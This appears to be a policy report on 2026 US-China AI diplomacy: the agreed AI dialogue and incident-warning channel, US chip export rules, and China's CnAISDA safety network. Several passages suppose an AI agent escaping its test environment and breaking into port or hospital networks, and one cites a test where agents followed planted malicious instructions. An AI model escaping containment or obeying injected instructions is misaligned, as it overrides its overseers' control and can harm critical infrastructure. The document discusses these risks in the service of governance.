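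In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over AI. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda too. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month.

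The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent the American one. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. China Daily's account has only one sentence on AI, which reports that the two sides discussed it but gives no details.

On 24 September, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The spokesman listed several trade topics, including tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment, but did not describe the AI discussion.

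Berkowitz wrote that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel that weekend. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that He Lifeng and Bessent had chaired the AI discussion themselves and that their teams had agreed there to set up the channel. The newspaper did not name its source. If the report is correct, the trade officials negotiated the channel and the two presidents approved it a few days later.

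### The September agreement in two versions

During his visit to Washington, Xi argued that rivals could cooperate on AI. On the White House lawn, he spoke of a shared responsibility to keep the technology "always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). In their meeting, he told Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to a paraphrase in Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026).

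The White House published its account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduced the passage on AI. Beijing's account of the AI results appeared the next day as the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

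| Clause | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
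| Warnings | Agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No corresponding item |

The two versions match closely apart from the vocabulary, so each government can at least hold the other to the commitments both have published. But both versions describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views, which puts it at the lowest level of ambition. Neither mentions testing models or requiring anything of companies. Only the channel goes further, and in both versions the governments have only agreed to create it.

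The American wording was "by" November and the Chinese was "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. The Korea Times took the American phrase to mean the meeting Trump and Xi were expected to hold in Shenzhen. If a conversation between presidents counts as the next exchange, both governments can report that the dialogue has taken place even if neither sends any specialists.

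The dispute over what to call AI began on 22 September, when Trump announced that his administration would call it "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, he wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the change, and China neither confirmed nor denied this. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's statement that China respected the American choice of term, which stopped short of adopting it. Some coverage, including Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), nevertheless presented the American version as settled.

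Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. By that definition, an ordinary AI agent that broke into a foreign network would not cause an "SI incident." The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But an official who didn't want to report an embarrassing event could cite the narrower definition, and a shared definition would prevent that.

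The Chinese text adds, outside its eight numbered items, that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts told the network that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The military memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but the two would need to connect, because if officers in one country mistook an escaped AI agent for an attack, a reassuring message sent to their finance ministry might reach them too late.

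### What the channel would need

Berkowitz noted after the summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent on a Saturday night, and the agent escapes its test environment and starts logging in to computers that run a port in California. For the US government to receive a useful warning, the company has to notice and tell the Chinese government. A Chinese official with the authority to report the incident then has to judge it serious enough to do so. Finally, someone in Washington has to be on duty to read the message and pass it to the port. If any of them fails to act, the Americans will learn of the intrusion only if they detect it on their own computers.

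The governments therefore need to define what counts as an incident. An AI agent escaping from a test clearly would. A criminal gang's use of a Chinese open-weight model is a harder case, since the developer may know nothing about the crime. The definition would have to exclude deliberate state hacking, so a government that reports an intrusion would also be claiming that it did not order it.

The two governments also need a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo would set it at unauthorised access, while Chan expects the governments to wait for serious physical or economic harm. Harm is easier to agree on, but it often becomes clear only after several days. They could also list sensitive targets, such as hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems, and report any entry into them at once. Officials could apply that rule within minutes of learning where the agent had gone, without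 waiting for a damage assessment.

Setting a reporting deadline means choosing between speed and accuracy. In the first hours, the Hangzhou company may know only that suspicious traffic came from its servers, so a report due within a day would be vague and perhaps wrong. With a week, the company could explain the cause, but American officials would have formed their own view by then. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would reduce the problem, provided both governments accepted that the first notice might need correcting.

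Each government would also have to name an office that is staffed around the clock, as the American and Russian nuclear centres already are. For AI, the duty staff would need a technical specialist on call, because a diplomat alone could not tell whether an account of a runaway agent was plausible. The September texts do not name an office for either government.

The last requirement is protection for what the governments share. A first notice could leave out how the agent broke in, but it would need to give the time of the intrusion, the affected computers, the steps taken to stop it and a statement that nobody ordered it. The port's engineers could use that information to shut the agent out without learning how to build one like it. The receiving government would also have to promise not to use the notice against the company, such as by treating it as grounds for a sanction. Otherwise the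 company would do better to stay quiet and hope that nobody traced the agent.

### Two agendas for the next round

Soon after the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

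Yuyuan Tantian set out three steps. It said the two governments should first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what makes a risk major and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens when one side fails to report. Finally, they should make AI part of the wider exchanges between the two countries, with China participating fully and more countries being heard.

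The proposal on reporting is more demanding than anything in the September texts. It covers most of what the channel needs and adds penalties for failing to report. These penalties would be hard to design because no court or inspector has authority over the two governments. The most likely penalty is that the side that was not warned would stop sending warnings too, which would destroy the channel.

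Yuyuan Tantian also argued that the governments need reports to build up a record of cases, and need those cases to learn how the risks develop. This is another reason for the low threshold Triolo favours.

Bessent described the American plans in his speech of 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he wanted the two sides to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", in addition to the exchange on testing models before release, and he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue.

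The warning channel is one of the few items that appear in both governments' plans. Bessent mentioned testing before release, which is missing from the Chinese list. Yuyuan Tantian wanted grades of risk, penalties for not reporting and a role for other countries, none of which appear in reports of Bessent's speech. The lists don't conflict, and a meeting could cover both, but officials who prepare for different subjects may spend the first day agreeing on an agenda.

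Another drawback of Beijing's order of work is that negotiators could argue for years over what counts as a major risk before anyone reports an incident. They could avoid this by starting with two or three examples that both sides clearly accept, such as an escaped agent entering a hospital network, and adding others as real cases come up.

The American item could be more or less ambitious, depending on what the two sides exchange. If officials explained their published testing rules to each other, they would still only be exchanging views. If each government ran the same test on its own companies' models and showed the other the results, they would reach the middle level, and each would learn something it could not have read in a public report. Bessent's phrase, "best practices", could mean either.

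In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) called the September agreement a good first step. But he pointed out that a system for reporting incidents starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He sees American policy as an obstacle, and Trump's opposition to new rules does make it hard for American negotiators to offer any.

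Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others could later adopt. A state can gather information from the companies on its territory, but it can't speak for the United States in a crisis, so the channel would still need a federal office on the American side.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

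Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent described their agreement on military decisions in two different ways, according to a Reuters report carried by the news site AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

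The two versions would have very different effects. A rule covering any military decision would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while one covering only the launch of a major operation would let a general order an offensive and then leave drones to choose their own targets for a month. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much more precise, because it is clear what counts as a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

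The Chinese account doesn't show which version is right. According to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against "safety risks" from AI and ensure it always remains under human control. He may have had weapons in mind, but the account doesn't mention military decisions.

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often say more in private than their officials publish. But without a published text, Chinese officers have no written rule to obey, and American diplomats can't quote it if China's army breaks the rule. Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how an AI error could start or widen a war. He wants governments to do that work "before paying a terrible price". Without such scenarios, officials would struggle to specify which decisions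 people must make.

The Shenzhen meeting also did little to advance the channel. Xi said the important thing now was to carry out what the leaders had already agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University made the same point to Global Times and added that working teams on both sides should communicate more to do this. The Chinese account of the meeting has no item on the channel and gives no date for the next dialogue.

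### The round reported for 27 November

United Daily News, the only outlet found to give a date for that dialogue, reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. It said their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. It did not name an official as the source for the date. In an article published on 24 November, Abiri still said only that the dialogue would take place in November.

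Searches of English- and Chinese-language news turned up no report of the meeting or any results. The two sides may have met quietly or announced the meeting late, but either would be unusual. Officials from both countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced this the following day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The ministry had also confirmed the September talks on AI within a few days. If November ended without a meeting, the governments missed the only deadline that appears in both versions of their agreement.

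### AI talks led by trade officials

Having He Lifeng and Bessent handle AI has clear advantages. The New York talks were the eighth round of their consultations, whereas the Geneva meeting was not repeated. Both men are senior enough to take a draft straight to their presidents, which probably helps explain how they got from a weekend of negotiation to a summit text in under a week.

The main disadvantage is that trade negotiators exchange concessions, such as a lower tariff for a larger purchase. A warning about an escaped AI agent is different because sending it also protects the sender from retaliation. If negotiators treat warnings as concessions, each side has a reason to withhold them until it gets something in return. Beijing might ask for chips, for example, and Washington for action against the copying of American models. Asia Times had expected intellectual property and the risks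 of frontier models to be on the same September agenda, which would make such bargaining easier.

Bessent also has to argue for competition with China while managing cooperation with it. In his CNBC interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he supported that week's tighter chip restrictions. A Chinese official hearing this may reasonably wonder whether Bessent wants information about an incident for safety or for advantage. Almost any senior American official would raise the same doubt, but it is stronger when one person handles both competition and cooperation.

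Uncertainty over the US–China trade truce is another problem. The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it by two months, according to Mint. It now expires on 10 January 2027, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). The truce's future and a set of tariff cuts appear to depend on Trump and Xi's meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne.

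If the trade talks fail and the truce lapses, He Lifeng and Bessent might stop meeting for a time, leaving the AI dialogue without its chairmen or scheduled meetings. If the warning channel ran through their staff, it could stop working at the same time, when the dispute would make officials more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

This outcome is avoidable, because neither government's version ties the channel to the truce, and the Chinese text lists the AI dialogue and the trade consultations as separate items. Bessent and He could keep the political dialogue, where their rank is useful, and give the channel to offices that stay open whatever happens to tariffs.

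The two militaries already have a similar arrangement for accidents at sea and in the air. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026), they reviewed how well both sides had followed written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on the agenda for their 2027 working group meeting. The officers do this routine work without having to negotiate tariffs. An AI channel would also benefit from its own written rules and a yearly review by the people who use it.

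### How to tell whether the channel is real

One public sign would be each government naming the office that sends and receives warnings. Another would be an announcement that the two offices had exchanged a test message. Either step would take little effort, so a long delay would suggest that officials disagree about something more basic, or that nobody has been given the job. The company reporting rules that Triolo calls for would be stronger evidence, because they impose costs on domestic companies that a government has less reason to accept if it wants the channel only for show. Chinese and American rules would also have to cover roughly the same events, or one side would send warnings about events that the other had no duty to report.

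Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the channel was being used. Both governments might keep a warning secret to protect the company involved, so a year without news would not prove that the channel was unused. Outsiders might still notice a warning's effect on how officials respond to an incident. If American officials found a Chinese AI agent in a port's computers and called it an accident from the first day, someone in Beijing had probably explained it to them.

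Some warnings would be more convincing signs of cooperation than others. Washington could warn Beijing about a criminal gang without harming itself, and might gain some credit for doing so. Admitting that a leading American company had lost control of an AI agent inside a Chinese network would be much harder, especially in the weeks after a failed trade deal, and a government that wanted only to appear cooperative would not do it.

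## Do American restrictions stop the talks?

No American export rule bars officials or scientists from meeting Chinese counterparts to discuss AI safety. The rules restrict what the two sides may give each other, such as chips, computing power and unpublished software. They barely affect an exchange of views, but they could obstruct a joint test of a model. They may also make Beijing less willing to meet. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 was a test of this, because Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

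### What the rules forbid and what they leave open

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and technical know-how, and some foreign products that depend on them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Most commercial software can go to China without a licence, but advanced AI chips need one. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese colleague visiting California also legally counts as exporting it to China.

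The Entity List restricts exports to named recipients. Once BIS lists an organisation, suppliers usually need a licence to send it anything the regulations cover, including ordinary software, and BIS often presumes it will refuse applications. A listing doesn't freeze the organisation's money or prevent Americans from meeting its staff.

Published information falls outside the regulations, even when the recipient is on the list. Information counts as published when someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes journal articles and model weights that anyone can download. Fundamental research is also exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy conditions. Since 2022 BIS has let companies release certain technology to listed organisations without a licence when they work together on technical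 standards.

| Activity | Chinese partner not on the list | Chinese partner on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing published research | No licence | No licence |
| Sharing open-source test software or open model weights | No licence | No licence |
| Sharing technology for standards work | Usually no licence | No licence for certain technology |
| Sending unpublished test software | Usually no licence | Licence |
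| Sending advanced AI chips | Licence | Licence |

Much of what safety researchers use is already public. Britain's AISI, for example, gives away its testing software, Inspect, so a Chinese institute can download it whether or not the US government has listed that institute. But researchers keep some tests private, often because a published test soon stops working once developers can train their models on the answers. An American university would need a licence to run a private test with a listed Chinese partner, and would probably not get one.

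Officials have more freedom under the export rules, because the government that wants an exchange can also permit it. The rules therefore need not stop Bessent's plan to share practices for testing models.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Few American developers would give a Chinese laboratory their best model's weights even if the law allowed it.

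### Safety counterparts on the Entity List

In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. The department cited support for China's military modernisation in both cases, and both organisations protested.

Both had also worked with foreigners on safety. Zhipu had signed the Seoul company safety commitments eight months before it was listed. BAAI had hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in 2024, and it belongs to CnAISDA, a network that had made its debut abroad a month before BAAI was listed. The United States had therefore restricted dealings with a member of the network that China was presenting as a partner for foreign safety institutes.

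Public contacts continued under American restrictions. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known Western AI scientists, spoke at BAAI's annual conference in June 2025. In 2026 AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It didn't need to ask the company for anything because the model's weights were public.

The effect on private contacts is much harder to see. A lawyer who isn't sure whether a workshop will stay within the exemptions can avoid risk by advising against going. The IEEE, a large American engineering association that also sets technical standards, showed similar caution in 2019. After Washington listed the telecoms company Huawei, the association barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. The law didn't require the ban, and the IEEE reversed it within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

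The public record shows that listed organisations can keep foreign contacts, but not how many they have lost. Nobody has counted the AI safety meetings that institutions avoided because of the restrictions. BIS could reduce this avoidance with little effort by publishing guidance on what a safety researcher may discuss with a listed institute.

### Testing and copying

American officials already test Chinese models without Chinese cooperation. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Users in any country would want to know about this weakness. But Commerce Secretary Howard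 Lutnick presented the results as evidence that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

That makes testing look like part of the competition. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and in 2025 Anthropic also excluded Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. Chinese researchers therefore have no authorised way to examine the best American models, while Americans can download the best Chinese ones and study them for months. If the two governments exchanged test results now, most of them would concern weaknesses in Chinese models.

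An open Chinese model would still be a sensible place to start. Each government could run the same published tests on the same weights, using its own chips, and compare the scores, so neither would have to export anything. If the scores differed, the testers would need to work out why together, and officials would learn whether the two sides can agree on a measurement before they negotiate over what counts as dangerous.

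The dispute over distillation, however, gives American companies a commercial reason to limit Chinese access to their models, and the accusations that US agencies made against six Chinese companies on 8 September 2026 give them an official one. Delegations from the two countries still met in New York 12 days later and discussed AI, so the accusations have not stopped the talks so far. Adding the accused companies to the Entity List would damage the talks more, because DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the few Chinese organisations that know how frontier models fail in practice.

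### The November chip rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service its rules didn't cover, because the seller sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas capacity to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

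The new rule limits this renting. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The exact threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", a BIS measure that is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000.

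DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, nearly three times the threshold. Testing a finished model takes far fewer chips, often no more than a few dozen. A Chinese safety institute renting chips abroad for a joint test would normally be well below the threshold.

Suppliers also need a licence if the chips they rent out will train or run models for Chinese organisations, even when those organisations are not direct customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the 90 days run out on 17 February 2027. Exporters also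 need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

Under the rule's exceptions, Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres on American soil, and overseas data centres can supply computing power for systems that only recommend products or content. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access and not received one. A court challenge could weaken the rule without any concession to China.

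Investors expected the rule to hurt Z.ai. The Business Times reported that the company's shares fell by as much as 6.8 per cent on 17 November, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent because investors thought Chinese developers would buy more domestic chips.

### An American quarrel behind the rule

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned in the week before the announcement. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he had confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a business executive whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese agent and are investigating over possible chip smuggling. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company linked to her.

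That dispute may explain why BIS (2026) credited other departments, describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. His department had therefore drafted a major new restriction on Chinese AI companies while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with their government.

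Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy, and that the Commerce Department wanted to show critics it had not become lenient (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). If officials in Beijing agree with him, they have less reason to treat the new chip rule as a deliberate insult before a summit, but also less reason to trust any assurance from Bessent that the restrictions will go no further.

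The scandal itself seems to have had little effect on the summit. Bessent and Trump both said that nobody had raised it with Xi.

### Which meetings went ahead

The Chinese government objected strongly on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement mentioned the AI dialogue.

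| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Washington announces the chip rule |
| 17 November | Two Chinese ministries condemn it |
| 18–20 November | Military officers meet in Shanghai to discuss avoiding accidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23–24 November | Officials hold their first farm trade talks in Beijing |
| 24 November | China extends its suspension of a ban on mineral exports |
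| 25 November | Washington proposes new tariffs, including 20% on China |
| 27 November | Reported date of the AI dialogue; no report that it took place |

Trade talks also continued. On 19 November the Commerce Ministry said it firmly opposed a series of recent American restrictions and, in the same answer, announced the farm talks, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*.

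These meetings are weaker evidence than they look. China was hosting the Shenzhen summit and would have embarrassed itself by cancelling. Trump wanted farm sales, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. A government can keep discussing farm trade while it loses interest in AI.

China's decision on minerals is more revealing. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. It suspended the ban in late 2025 as part of the trade truce, and the suspension was to end on 27 November 2026. Beijing could have punished Washington for the chip rule by letting the suspension end, but eight days after the rule it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (VOA, 2026). The Business Times had described a tacit bargain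 in which China supplied minerals and Washington held back new technology restrictions. The chip rule broke that bargain, at least in China's view, but China still kept its side for another two months.

Beijing may be saving its leverage. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the extension ends around the same time as the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. If the truce collapses, China can restore the ban two weeks later.

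China reacted similarly to the proposed tariffs, with its Commerce Ministry asking for dialogue while reserving the right to respond. China's ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, said on 26 November that Beijing would keep negotiating and that Xi was very likely to attend the G20 summit in the United States in December, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026).

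A memorandum between the two militaries on preventing accidents was delayed. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributed the slow progress to disagreements inside the American government. The AI dialogue was apparently delayed too, since no report of a November meeting has appeared.

The chip rule might explain that silence, but there is no direct evidence that it does. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong had expected Beijing to respond with targeted measures that left the truce alone, and postponing an AI meeting would fit that description. But Beijing announced no postponement, and a protest works only if the other side knows about it. The tariff proposal, slow preparations or a meeting held in private could also explain why nobody reported one.

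### What happened in 2023 and 2024

Earlier talks also went ahead despite American restrictions. In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, and a month later Xi and Biden agreed to start the AI talks that took place in Geneva. On 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. The Chinese delegation protested at the meeting against American restrictions on AI but did not walk out.

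No second round followed the Geneva talks, but the largest new package of American restrictions in 2024 came too late to explain why. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records that BIS issued two chip rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List on 2 December 2024. That was more than six months after Geneva, and Biden had only seven weeks left in office. China banned mineral exports within a day or so, and VOA notes that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation. Beijing therefore answered chip restrictions in 2024 with trade restrictions of its own, and there is no evidence that it also responded by refusing to discuss AI.

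Beijing sometimes breaks off talks, and it announces when it does. In August 2022 it cancelled military meetings and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said in a Bloomberg report, carried by The Business Times, that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan". Beijing's record of cancellations suggests that Taiwan upsets them far more. A large arms sale to Taiwan may threaten the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would.

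Washington restricted chips in both periods, so the restrictions can't explain why AI talks lapsed in 2024 and resumed in 2026. Unlike in 2024, the presidents met repeatedly in 2026, and they had a trade truce to protect and a published deadline for the next AI exchange. Washington had also kept chips off the agenda. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September talks in New York excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Leaving them out probably made the meeting easier to hold, but it also removed the subject on which China most wanted progress.

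### Do restrictions poison the talks or make them possible?

The better argument that American restrictions harm the talks is that they limit what Chinese officials will say, even if those officials keep attending. A Chinese company whose AI agent escapes may be running it on smuggled chips, or on rented ones that will soon need a licence. A useful warning to Washington would identify the servers involved, which might reveal where the company gets its computing power. American officials could then cut off the supply. The stricter the chip rules, the more a company has to lose by reporting an accident. The harm would stay invisible because both governments would keep meeting as before.

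This danger is plausible but undocumented, since there are no known messages sent through the warning channel so far. A promise not to use warnings against the companies involved would reduce it. But if that promise covered export controls, Bessent would have difficulty defending it in Congress, where Lutnick has already faced criticism for doing too little about chips reaching China.

Kyle Chan argues that Trump's confidence in his country's lead gives him more room to approve talks. Chan did not claim, in the AFP report carried by The Straits Times, that chip restrictions produce this confidence. But his argument suggests that if the restrictions help preserve the lead, they may also preserve Trump's willingness to talk. Bessent, who wants American laboratories to keep their lead, comes close to this position. He told CNBC after Shenzhen that the agreement on human control of military operations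 had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times.

The extended argument fits the timing in November, when Trump met Xi three days after the US government tightened the rules. Mint cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations. But he had agreed to the dialogue in May and to the warning channel in September, before the tighter rules existed, so he evidently didn't need them to talk. A president who feels sure of winning may welcome talks but still refuse limits, as Trump has.

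The two arguments are compatible, because one is about Washington's willingness to meet and the other is about Beijing's willingness to make concessions. If both are right, we should expect frequent meetings that achieve little, which matches the record so far. The claim that restrictions stop the talks outright has the least support, since China protested against new restrictions in 2024 and 2026 but kept meeting American officials each time.

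### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be an explanation of what happened to the November dialogue. If Chinese officials say they delayed it because of the chip rule while trade and military meetings continued, restrictions will have blocked AI talks in at least one case. If the two sides met quietly, or American officials caused the delay, the rule did not block the dialogue.

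The next test comes on 17 February, when data centres that lack a licence must stop serving their larger Chinese customers. Until then, Chinese companies can treat the rule partly as a threat. A working session on the warning channel after that date would be good evidence that the talks can survive real losses. The evidence would be stronger if the trade truce had also lapsed, because Beijing would no longer be attending just to protect the truce.

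Chan's argument would be tested if a Chinese model overtook the best American ones on widely accepted benchmarks. He would presumably expect Trump to become warier of talks. If Trump carried on as before, that would suggest the lead matters less than his relationship with Xi. The best evidence on whether the restrictions do hidden harm to safety would be a warning from Beijing about an accident at a company using chips it was not supposed to have.

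## Can China's AI safety bodies speak for the state?

No Chinese AI safety institute has publicly known power to commit the government or to make a company change its models. The CnAISDA network includes many of the country's leading experts on frontier risks, but ministries and regulators hold the power to give orders. They have used that power mainly to control the content AI systems produce for the public. An agreement on testing or warnings needs both people who understand the models and people who can instruct the companies.

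### How CnAISDA came about

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took hold after the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, draws on dozens of interviews to reconstruct what followed. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after comments from the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not runaway AI. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai nevertheless began competing to become the national institute, and some websites already claimed to represent one.

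By launching a network in Paris in February 2025, China avoided choosing a winner. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), CnAISDA has eight founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
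- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CAICT and CCID belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member, since it had done little on AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support, or may represent industrial development among members who care more about safety.

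The leading figures are well connected. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public spokesperson, although the Carnegie researchers did not find her name on the network's website.

Fu said CnAISDA had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, publicly confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). But nobody has published the terms of that support. In 2025 the network had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its members therefore presumably paid for its work.

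Even the name varies with the audience. The English version puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese puts development first.

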